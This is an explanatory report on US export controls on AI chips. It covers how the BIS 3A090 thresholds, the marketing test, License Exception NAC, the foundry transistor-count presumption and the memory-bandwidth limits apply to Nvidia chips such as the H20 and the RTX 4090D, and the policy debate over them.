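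BIS did not explain why it used marketing instead of a technical feature to separate the two groups. One likely reason is that TPP and density cannot distinguish two cards made from the same silicon, and BIS had just dropped the interconnect bandwidth limit that had kept gaming cards out of the 2022 entry. Marketing is also easy to check, since a company that wants data center customers has to advertise to them. BIS asked the public for parameters that would separate the chips "more granularly", and researchers have since proposed separating them by architecture.

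The table applies the test to six Nvidia cards, using commonly quoted specifications. The classifications follow from those figures and are not BIS rulings.

| Card | Sold for | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Data centers | 1940 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4070 | Gaming | about 1870 | 6.3 | Excluded by Note 2 |
| L20 | Data centers | 1912 | 3.1 | Below the thresholds |
| L40 | Data centers | 2896 | 4.8 | 3A090.b |
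| RTX 4090D | Gaming | about 4710 | 7.7 | Excluded by Note 2 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a |

### The RTX 4090 and RTX 4090D

The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but its TPP of about 5285 is too high for the exclusion in Note 2, so it falls under 3A090.a. In late December 2023, Nvidia launched a reduced version for China, the RTX 4090D, with 114 active processor blocks instead of 128. At the same clock speed, this lowers the TPP to about 4710, which is 2 percent below the limit of 4800. Nvidia could have kept 116 blocks and stayed under the limit, with a TPP of about 4790.

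With a performance density of 7.7, the 4090D would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia marketed it for data centers. Because it is a gaming card, it is outside 3A090 altogether. The L20, which Nvidia sells for data centers, uses the same die but has only about 40 percent of the 4090D's TPP.

The L20 is still the better chip for some AI purposes, since the 4090D has 24 gigabytes of memory, half as much as the L20. Both chips can exchange data with other chips only through a PCIe slot. But a company in China can buy 4090Ds and install them in servers, and Note 2 depends on what the maker designed and advertised the chip for, not on what the buyer does with it.

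### License Exception NAC

License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) still allows exports of the full RTX 4090 to China without an individual license. This 2023 exception covers data center chips in 3A090.b, as well as gaming and other non-data-center chips with a TPP of 4800 or more.

Before using License Exception NAC to ship to China, Macau or another country in Group D:5, the exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notice. If they object, the exporter must apply for a license. Otherwise, BIS's online system issues a confirmation number on the 25th day. One notice can cover several shipments under the same order. NAC never covers military users or uses.

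In its December 2023 answers to exporters, BIS said that a notice must include:

- the chip's TPP and performance density
- a datasheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed it
- the buyer, the end user and the expected use
- the quantity and value

Meeting the technical criteria does not guarantee approval. BIS said it would also consider the quantity, the end user and the end use, so it declined to publish a list of eligible chips. Each notice can name only one end user and cannot include a distributor, and the confirmation is valid only for the exporter who filed it. These conditions might work for a company buying a few hundred cards for its own use, but hardly for a gaming card that shops sell to the public. That may be why Nvidia preferred a card that needed no notice.

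In January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to set up a formal interagency review of NAC notices, with a right to appeal refusals. It also asked BIS to keep a public register of licenses by product type and to speed up applications for chips comparable to those it had already approved. Companies could otherwise learn what BIS would approve only through "rumors and by conducting market research". BIS had already answered a similar request for licensing data in the 2023 rule, saying that the law generally requires it to keep such information confidential.

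### Where the marketing test is unclear

BIS did not define "designed or marketed" in Note 2. Because of the "or", a chip designed for gaming seems to lose the exclusion if its maker also advertises it for data centers. The effect of advertising by someone else is less clear. Nvidia sells gaming processors to companies that build and sell the finished cards, and one of those companies or a reseller could promote a card for AI servers without Nvidia's involvement.

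Some products also have more than one market. A workstation card, for example, may go into an engineer's desktop or a rack of servers. In its instructions for NAC notices, BIS asks whether a chip is for "datacenter or consumer use", but workstations, cars and factory robots fit neither category. Chips for all three should qualify for the exclusion under the wording of Note 2 if their TPP is low enough, because the note requires only that a chip not be for data centers.

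The test is clearer for computers that contain a chip. A chip that Note 2 excludes does not bring a laptop or server under 4A090. A general-purpose computer falls under 4A090 if it contains even one chip covered by 3A090. A commenter called this too broad for civilian products, but BIS kept the rule so that companies could not avoid the control by building the chip into something larger. BIS made an exception for specialized machines, such as DNA sequencers, that it does not classify as computers.

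### Why factories could not rely on designers' figures

Many chip designers have no factory and send their designs to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC. Another company often packages the finished dies. The designer calculates the TPP, and the foundry may have no reliable way to check it. BIS noted that contracts can prohibit a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file.

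In October 2023, BIS told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was a warning sign. The 50 billion figure was probably also based on the A100, which has about 54 billion transistors and HBM, though BIS did not say so. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company combine it with others into a controlled product.

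The best-known failure came to light in October 2024, when analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. Since 2020, US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei without a license. Another customer had apparently ordered the dies, which then reached Huawei. BIS did not name this case when it explained the January 2025 rule, but it called the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "not hypothetical" and described persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies.

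### The foundry presumption

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centers. The data center part prevents a customer from avoiding the control just by calling the chip a gaming product. The presumption covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, which includes the processors in many phones and laptops. The presumption does not apply to other exporters, such as a shop selling finished graphics cards.

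A foundry or packager could originally overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **The designer's figures.** It can accept a datasheet or statement of TPP and performance density from a designer that BIS has approved, or from one that is "authorized".
- **The foundry's own packaging.** If the foundry packages the chip itself outside Macau and Group D:5, it can attest that the finished product is below the transistor limit.
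- **An approved packager.** If one of the packaging companies on BIS's list does the work, that company can make the same attestation.

BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies and 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country and has no parent company in Macau or Group D:5. It must give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a customer that seems to overpay or gives a freight company as the final destination.

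Authorized status was meant to be temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cutoff from April 13 to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply for approval and BIS more time to process applications. After the cutoff, a designer that meets the criteria must apply for approval and stays authorized for only 180 days after applying.

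### The transistor limits

The limit applies to the finished package, so splitting a design into several dies does not help if they end up together.

| Date of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Not stated |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS did not explain the higher limits, but they probably leave room for ordinary processors, which gain transistors with each generation. In the text that BIS reprinted in February 2025, the 35 billion limit applies to exports "completed in 2027" and the 40 billion limit starts in 2029, so neither covers 2028. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to continue through 2028, but a cautious foundry might go back to 30 billion for that year.

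The same text contains a more serious slip. In one paragraph, BIS tells foundries to presume that chips *below* the transistor limits fall under 3A090.a, which contradicts the rest of the note. BIS clearly meant chips *exceeding* the limits, as it wrote in its explanation of the rule.

The foundry can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. BIS warns that this estimate may be much too high. For example, TSMC's 7-nanometer process can fit about 91 million transistors per mm². For the A100's 826 mm², this gives about 75 billion, nearly 40 percent more than the chip has. If the estimate is over the limit, the foundry can instead use standard software to count the transistors in the layout file.

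### Why a transistor count can stand in for TPP

Multiply-accumulate circuits are made of transistors, so a chip with very few transistors cannot have a very high TPP. A foundry also knows the die area and the process it used without relying on the customer. BIS preferred "verifiable" measures like this and considered a chip below the transistor limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

A chip can still have many transistors and a low TPP, because transistors also make up memory, control circuits and other parts that add nothing to TPP. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors but a TPP well below 1600. If a small company without approved or authorized status designed a similar chip, it would fail the transistor count test, and the foundry would have to treat it as a data center AI chip. Apple avoids this because BIS has approved it as a designer.

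Errors that clear a controlled chip matter more for security. Google's TPU v4, an AI chip for data centers, has 22 billion transistors and a TPP of 4400 on less than 600 mm², according to its published specifications. Its performance density is therefore at least 7.3, which puts it under 3A090.a, but an exact transistor count would clear it. The quick estimate is less accurate, but it could give as many as 55 billion transistors and so correctly stop the chip.

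A smaller chip could fall under 3A090.a and still have fewer than 30 billion transistors, even on a generous estimate. One-fifth of an H100, for example, would have about 16 billion transistors on 163 mm². Its TPP would be about 3170 and its performance density 19.4, the same as the H100's, so it would be well inside 3A090.a. The transistor count therefore works best for large chips and poorly for the small, dense ones that BIS introduced performance density to catch.

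### How BIS narrowed the rule in November 2026

In its November 2026 rule, BIS limited whose chips a foundry can clear with a transistor count. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, that foundries can no longer use their own packaging check or an approved packager's attestation for designers located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries the rule added to the license requirement, such as Singapore. The same restriction applies to designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of those places. For all these designers, only the route through approved or authorized designer status remains.

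The table combines this change with the January 2025 criteria for approved and authorized status.

| Designer | Before November 2026 | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or another approved US company | Own figures or transistor count | No change |
| Taiwanese-owned company in Taiwan, not approved | Own figures if authorized, or transistor count | No change |
| Locally owned company in Singapore, not approved | Transistor count | Must first obtain BIS approval |
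| Company with a parent in China | Transistor count | No route, because it cannot obtain approval |

The last row could affect products that have little to do with AI. A foundry could previously clear a Chinese company's 20-billion-transistor phone processor by packaging it outside China and counting the transistors. The foundry now has to treat the processor as a 3A090.a chip and obtain a license wherever one is required for such chips.

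BIS said the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. 이 describes the target as Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that divide AI chips into parts below the transistor limit and have them made in South Korea or Taiwan. Because the restriction covers every unapproved designer located in the five added countries, a foundry no longer has to find a hidden Chinese owner before refusing to rely on the transistor count. Unapproved designers that are genuine local companies can't use the count either.

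### Industry's objections

According to 이, smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor count. 이's article warns that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies could lose business. Six of those packaging companies, including Samsung, are on BIS's approved list. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises affected companies to consider submitting them.

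Earlier objections were mostly about complexity. One commenter on the 2022 rules wrote that only a small group of specialists could understand them, and that smaller companies might stop legal trade out of caution. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the TPP calculation and added more warning signs to its guidance. Another commenter argued that companies' own compliance programs reduced the need for new controls. BIS replied that such programs only follow the rules as written and cannot replace them. The TSMC case later strengthened BIS's position, because a foundry's compliance program is of limited use if the customer lies about who will receive the chips.

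The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that foreign customers were avoiding American technology even when the rules did not affect them, because they feared future restrictions they could not fully understand. In 2023, BIS had tried to spare foreign buyers from having to classify these products themselves by requiring exporters to print the classification on their invoices.

The association also asked whether "headquartered" refers to where a company is incorporated or to a broader test of its ties to a country. The answer has mattered more since November 2026, because a foundry must now know where a designer's ultimate parent is headquartered before it can rely on a transistor count.

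## Memory bandwidth, which the compute thresholds leave out

Nvidia's H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but 19 percent more memory bandwidth. The 3A090 thresholds do not include memory bandwidth, so the entry did not cover the H20, whose TPP is just under 2400. Yet memory bandwidth, more than compute, often limits how fast a chip can run a trained language model. In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20, partly because of its memory bandwidth, but it did so through letters to chipmakers and did not change the published thresholds.

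### Prefill and decode

A chip runs a language model in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can read a weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. With a single user, the chip has to read the weights again for every new token, and it performs only two operations with each weight it reads.

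*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) compares chips by how many operations they can perform per byte read from memory. Each second, the H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations and read 4 trillion bytes, or 74 operations per byte. The figure for the H100 is about 590. Decode for one user with 8-bit weights needs only two operations per byte, so almost all of either chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Prefill of a long prompt needs a thousand or more, which exceeds both chips' figures, so the H100 benefits fully from its faster arithmetic.

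### A worked example

Take a model with 40 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 40 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of either chip. If the chip reads every weight once per output token, its speed for one user has a ceiling:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

This gives 4,000 ÷ 40 = 100 tokens per second for the H20 and 3,350 ÷ 40, or about 84, for the H100. Each token requires 80 billion operations, which the H20 performs in 0.27 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds. Nvidia could have cut the H20's arithmetic speed by another 97 percent without slowing this user down.

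A data center usually serves many users at once, so the chip reads each weight once and applies it to one token from every conversation in the batch. On the H20, reading the weights still takes 10 milliseconds, but each extra user adds 0.27 milliseconds of arithmetic, so arithmetic becomes the slower part at about 37 users. On the H100, this happens at about 295 users.

| Users in the batch | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second |
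|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 84 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,340 |
| 37 | 3,700 | 3,100 |
| 64 | 3,700 | 5,360 |
| 128 | 3,700 | 10,720 |
| 295 or more | 3,700 | about 24,700 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 users, and with very large batches it is 6.7 times as fast, which equals the ratio of their TPPs.

Long conversations shift the balance back. For each one, the chip stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, and it has to read that cache for every new token. Users cannot share it as they share the weights. Suppose each cache takes up one gigabyte. Beside the weights, the H20's 96 gigabytes of memory have room for 56 conversations and the H100's 80 gigabytes for 40. With the memory full, either chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read all of it. The H20 then produces about 2,330 tokens per second and the H100 about 1,675. (This leaves out the arithmetic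 on the caches themselves.)

The H20 is much slower than the H100 at prefill. It takes at least 1.08 seconds to process a prompt of 4,000 tokens, compared with 0.16 seconds for the H100. With a single user, the H20 makes up the lost time once the answer reaches about 475 tokens. Liu calculates that a larger model running on 16 chips at half their peak speed takes at least 256 milliseconds to process a prompt of about 8,000 tokens on H20s, and at least 38 milliseconds on H100s.

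### Measured comparisons

Real systems fall short of these ceilings, sometimes by a lot. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measures single-user decode on four Nvidia chips, using models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The L4, which has slow memory, reached about 81 percent of its peak bandwidth. The H100 reached only 27 percent because the server's CPU took too long to launch each small piece of work. The tests did not include an H20, but the same delay would probably erase most of its lead over the H100 on models this small.

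Large models running on many chips lose time to communication between the chips instead. For a model like DeepSeek-V3 serving one user on 16 H20s, Liu calculates a minimum of 4.9 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights takes only 0.6 milliseconds of that, while delays in starting exchanges between chips take 4.0.

These delays are a reason to be cautious about the widely repeated claim that the H20 is over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. Patel and colleagues made the claim in November 2023, before the H20 went on sale, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) used the figure in its April 2025 case for restricting the chip. The figure is close to the 19 percent difference in memory bandwidth, so it probably describes decode with few users.

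*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers in China, compares the H20 with the H800, which matches the H100 in memory bandwidth and in 8-bit and 16-bit speed. At rental prices of $1.85 per hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800, the H20 was 2.72 times as efficient per dollar at generating text, while the H800 was 3.12 times as efficient per dollar at training. Without adjusting for price, one H20 generated text at about 95 percent of an H800's speed but trained at only about 11 percent.

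*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On math problems with long answers, the H20s took 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s. On a game with many short turns, the H800s took as little as 53 percent as long as the H20s, because the model had to process new input at every turn. The six H20s had 3.6 times the total memory bandwidth of the two H800s but were at most about twice as fast, so comparing bandwidth alone would overstate their advantage.

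The H100 does better in services with many users. In *Together with SGLang*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, for the Chinese company Ant Group. A server with eight H20s processed 16,500 input tokens per second in prefill or produced 5,700 output tokens per second in decode. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives 52,300 and 22,300 for a server with eight H100s, or 3.2 and 3.9 times as many. The H100 test used prompts half as long and spread the model over more chips, which probably helped. Even so, the gap was well below the 6.7-fold difference in TPP.

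Ant Group's results also show the H20 approaching its compute limit. Raising the number of conversations per chip from 32 to 48 increased output by only 6 percent, from 675 to 714 tokens per second. Zhang and colleagues attribute such diminishing gains to both computation and communication.

Speculative decoding gives clearer evidence. The system drafts several tokens ahead and has the main model check them together, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. The checking uses spare arithmetic capacity. Going from two draft tokens to four raised the H20's output by 21 percent with one conversation per chip, but lowered it by 18 percent with 32 conversations, because the chip then had no spare capacity.

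When serving a single user, the H20 can come fairly close in speed to much newer chips. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a server with H20s produced 271 tokens per second, compared with a reported 383.7 on Nvidia's B300. At the bit lengths used, the B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed, but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. The H20s tested were a later version with 141 gigabytes of memory, needed heavily tuned software, and had room for only one user when the text was a million tokens long.

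### Why decode became more important

BIS's 2023 rationale for restricting the A800 and H800 focused on training. In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made reasoning models common. These models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer does 21 times as much decoding as one that gives a 500-token answer directly.

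Decode also became a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Gao and colleagues timed this process on a software engineering task. An average training step took 366 seconds, with 54 percent of that time spent generating text and 23 percent spent updating the weights.

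A company can therefore use H20s, which are slow at training, to get more out of its stronger chips. Yan and colleagues had H20s generate the attempts while H800s updated the weights. On the same budget, this mixed cluster trained up to 1.5 times as fast as a cluster with only one type of chip.

Not all of the growth in AI use favors memory bandwidth. An AI agent that works through a task in 30 to 50 turns must read new files, test results or web pages at each turn. Gao and colleagues find that such work depends more on prefill, where the H20 is weak.

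### The control on separately sold memory

BIS's December 2024 control on HBM, 3A090.c, applies above a bandwidth density of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. By commonly quoted specifications, a third-generation stack (HBM3) delivers 819 gigabytes per second on about 120 mm², or almost 7 per square millimeter. A GDDR6 chip, the kind of memory on many gaming cards, delivers 64 gigabytes per second on 168 mm², or about 0.4. The limit thus separates stacked memory from ordinary memory, falling well below the HBM3 figure and well above the GDDR6 one. The law firm Covington (2024) places the limit at the level of HBM2, the second generation.

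According to Covington, BIS justified the control partly by the role that HBM stacks play in producing advanced chips. This helps explain why the paragraph leaves out memory already packaged with a processor. BIS wanted to keep HBM away from Chinese chipmakers, and Huawei cannot easily put a stack permanently attached to an H20 into one of its own processors. But the exclusion meant that a Chinese company that needed a license to buy HBM3 by itself could still get 96 gigabytes of it with every H20 it bought.

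License Exception HBM, which lets chipmakers send some memory to packaging companies without an individual license, also relies on compute. For packagers based in the United States or a partner country, BIS generally requires that the finished product stay within the technical thresholds of 3A090, which do not measure the speed of the attached memory.

According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), several Taiwanese companies abused the exclusion in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis later judged that this trade had stopped. Chinese companies had also stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the control took effect, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each.

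### The April 2025 letters

According to an Nvidia securities filing, the government told the company on April 9, 2025, that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, to other countries in Group D:5, or to companies based there. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that the restrictions also applied to AMD's MI308.

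The best-known numbers come from a different company. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese clients about three limits, and The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* repeats them:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second or more of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second or more of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 gigabytes per second or more for the two combined

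A chip needed a license if it reached any one of these limits. BIS did not put them into 3A090, and they are known from a Financial Times report of what one chipmaker told its customers. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) gives the same figures but relies on that report, so it is not independent confirmation.

The limits also don't quite match Nvidia's description, which would put them at the H20's own specifications of 4,000 for memory bandwidth and 900 for interconnect bandwidth. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the first limit, and its interconnect bandwidth is below the second. The government may have sent the companies different terms, or Nvidia may have summarized loosely.

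The table applies Intel's reported limits to five chips, using commonly quoted specifications in gigabytes per second. It assumes that input and output bandwidth means the total in both directions.

| Chip | Memory | Input and output | Combined | Limits reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 4,000 | 900 | 4,900 | Memory, combined |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 3,700 | 1,200 | 4,900 | All three |
| Nvidia A30 | 933 | 200 | 1,133 | None |
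| Nvidia L20 | 864 | 64 | 928 | None |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | about 1,398 | about 128 | about 1,526 | None |

A chip can't come close to both of the other limits without exceeding the combined one. For example, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,399 and an input and output bandwidth of 1,099 would stay under the first two limits, but its total of 2,498 would exceed the combined limit of 1,700. Nvidia developed the RTX Pro 6000D for China after the letters, and its memory bandwidth is just below 1,400, which is further evidence that the reported limit was real.

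### The H20's licensing in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the letter took effect. It first expected a $5.5 billion charge for the lost business. In May it told investors that the actual charge was $4.5 billion, for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

The administration changed course in July 2025 and signaled that it might allow H20 sales. Fortune (2025) described the decision as part of a truce in the trade war with China. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales in return for licenses.

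By then, China itself was increasingly blocking sales. In the autumn, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, according to IFP, apparently to promote domestic chips. IFP also considers it possible that Beijing wanted leverage to obtain a stronger Nvidia chip, the B30A.

The H20 is well within the limits BIS set for case-by-case review in January 2026, including the agency's first published limit on a finished processor's memory bandwidth, 6,500 gigabytes per second. But it may not qualify, because Nvidia made it for China. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) explains that the policy covers chips that were on commercial sale in the United States that month. The policy also made the H20 less important by opening the same review to the much faster H200. Companies still used many H20s, which LMSYS described in August 2026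 as widely deployed.

### The case for restricting the H20

In April 2025, shortly before Nvidia disclosed the letter, the Institute for Progress argued that the thresholds were set before running models became essential to developing them, through reinforcement learning and the production of artificial training data. By then, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered H20s worth $16 billion, or about 1.3 million chips.

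The institute's legal argument relied on an existing rule about supercomputers. BIS defines a supercomputer partly as a system that performs at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and the institute estimated that they would fit in less than half that space. To comply, the three buyers would have had to divide their order among roughly 500 separate clusters, which the institute considered very unlikely.

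The government gave Nvidia a similar reason, the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. Nvidia's account of the letter does not mention decode or reasoning models as a reason, although the use of memory bandwidth as a criterion suggests officials had them in mind.

For the longer term, the institute proposed two ways to change the published rules. BIS could restrict any data center chip packaged with HBM that 3A090.c would cover if the memory were sold separately, or it could add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and performance density. The first option would be simple, but it would cover older products such as the A30, whose HBM2 provides only 933 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. A bandwidth limit could leave those out, and BIS could raise or lower it as chips changed.

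The institute also argued that every H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have gone to chips for American buyers. This is plausible for future production but does not apply to chips Nvidia had already made. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge suggests it could not easily sell much of that stock elsewhere.

### Nvidia's case against

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in May 2025 that China already had AI and would keep developing it with or without American chips. He argued that the restrictions protected Chinese chipmakers from competition at home and so made them stronger abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a related argument to defend the reversal in July. He described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the United States should keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

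This argument depends on whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. In April 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei could make about one million Ascend 910Cs from its stockpiled parts, each with about 60 percent of an H100's performance at running models. AI Frontiers estimated in February 2026 that China's own HBM production that year would be enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, though it called the estimate highly uncertain. If Huawei can sell every chip it can find memory for, an H20 sold to Alibaba doesn't cost Huawei a sale and adds to China's total computing power.

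Nvidia's argument is stronger over the long term. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to switch to Huawei's once it can supply more of them. But China's ban on H20 purchases showed that the Chinese government could push companies toward domestic chips even when the US was willing to license American ones.

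## How well the thresholds judge newer chip designs

Nvidia made the H20 by slowing down an existing chip. Ning and Wentzlaff, computer architects at Princeton, studied how fast a chip could be if a company designed it for the limits from the start. In a paper presented at the International Symposium on Computer Architecture in June 2025, they searched a large range of designs that comply with US limits on TPP, interconnect bandwidth and performance density. The best designs ran language models 4 percent faster at prefill and 27 percent faster at decode than a restricted chip.

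The gain at prefill is small because TPP limits peak arithmetic speed directly. A designer can only raise the share of that peak the chip uses, for example from 70 to 73 percent. At decode, the designer can add memory bandwidth, which the thresholds do not cover. Nvidia made a slightly larger step within the A100 line, raising bandwidth by 31 percent, from 1,555 gigabytes per second on the 40-gigabyte version to 2,039 on the 80-gigabyte one. The simulated gain at decode looks modest compared with the H20, which Nvidia sold with almost twice the bandwidth of the faster A100 and less than half its TPP.

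In the doctoral thesis *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), Ning calls the current rules counterintuitive to chip architects. In a talk on the same research, *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability* (2025), Ning argues that rules based on a chip's architecture could reduce the extra manufacturing cost of complying.

### Predicting speed from more than TPP

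Ning and Wentzlaff also looked at how well TPP predicts a chip's speed on real work. Designs with the same TPP can vary a lot in speed, and adding a limit on an architectural feature narrows the range. In their best case, a combined measure gave a range 42.4 times narrower than theoretical compute alone did.

Such a large factor can arise when the second measure is memory bandwidth. For example, a group of chips with a TPP just under 2400 might have memory bandwidths from 800 to 4,000 gigabytes per second. With a 40-gigabyte model and one user, their decode ceilings would run from 20 to 100 tokens per second, a spread of 80. Limiting the group to bandwidths between 800 and 880 would give ceilings from 20 to 22, a spread of 2, which is 40 times narrower. Most of that factor comes from choosing a narrow band for the quantity that limits decode. The same band would do little for prefill, so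 "up to 42.4 times" describes the most favorable combination, and BIS should not expect it from every choice of second measure.

The result is still useful to a regulator, because BIS cannot tell from TPP alone whether a chip just below the limit will serve one user at 20 tokens per second or 100.

### Separating gaming chips by architecture

3A090 now separates data center chips from gaming chips by how the maker designed and marketed them. Ning and Wentzlaff propose using architectural features instead, with limits written so that gaming chips are inherently slow at AI.

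BIS already gives technical features some weight. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* quotes Kendler saying that a chip not marketed for data centers "may still be designed for data center use based on the technical characteristics". The article's example is a gaming card with a cooler suited to crowded servers. But a cooler is easy to replace and has no effect on how fast the chip runs a model.

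Later work from the same Princeton group supports the idea that some features affect language models much more than other programs. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, studied ways to slow a chip while it is running, which is a different purpose from export control. They simulated an A100 and cut back one part at a time:

| Change to the simulated A100 | Loss at prefill | Loss at decode |
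|---|---|---|
| Shared (L2) cache cut to one-eighth | 80 percent | 3 percent |
| Delay in reaching that cache raised eightfold | 3 percent | 80 percent |

The cache is a small, fast memory on the chip. Six other programs, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics, generally slowed far less than the language models. Switching off processor cores slowed almost everything.

The proposal also has a weakness, because these results show that a cap on cache size would hardly affect decode and a longer cache delay would hardly affect prefill. A rule would therefore have to restrict at least two features to limit both phases. Otherwise a company could buy chips with different weaknesses and use each for the phase it handles well. The six programs were also short samples, and none was a commercial game.

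Memory bandwidth would be easier to check, but a bandwidth limit could restrict gaming cards before data center cards. Nvidia's L4, a data center card, reads its memory at 300 gigabytes per second, while the RTX 4070, a gaming card with the same die, reads at 504. Restricting the RTX 4070 first may be sensible for decode, but it wouldn't protect gaming sales. The limit would also become outdated quickly. A limit of 1,100 gigabytes per second would have allowed the RTX 4090, at 1,008, but restricted its 2025 successor, the RTX 5090, at 1,792.

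Some restrictions on gaming cards exist only in software. According to Gupta and colleagues, Nvidia's drivers stop RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly with one another, but the startup Tiny Corp. released modified drivers in June 2024 that remove the block. To prevent such workarounds, a rule would have to require limits in the chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that designers make chips that excel at training or at running models, but rarely make them deliberately bad at anything else. It notes, however, that some chips for running models lack operations needed for training, which would make them hard to repurpose. Limiting a gaming chip's AI performance would be harder, because games increasingly use neural networks to draw and sharpen images.

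### Four-bit number formats

Nvidia's Blackwell generation added circuits for numbers shorter than 8 bits, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. The B200's score is the same at every number length, but the B300's is highest at 4 bits, so its TPP rose much faster than its speed in longer formats. The table uses commonly quoted specifications, which for the B300 are those of its fastest version.

| Bit length | B200, trillion operations per second | B200 score | B300, trillion operations per second | B300 score |
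|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 8 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

The B300's TPP is 67 percent higher than the B200's. That matches the improvement for someone who processes long prompts in 4 bits, but a developer who trains in 16 bits gains only 11 percent. Both figures overstate the gain for decode with a single user, because the two chips have the same memory bandwidth.

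Both chips are so far above 4800 that none of this changes their classification. It could matter for a smaller chip built only for 4-bit numbers. Roughly sixteen 4-bit multipliers fit in the area of one 16-bit multiplier. If a designer replaced all the A100's multipliers this way and could supply the new ones with data, the chip would perform about 5,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Its TPP would be about 20,000, four times the A100's, even though it could not train a model in 16 bits.

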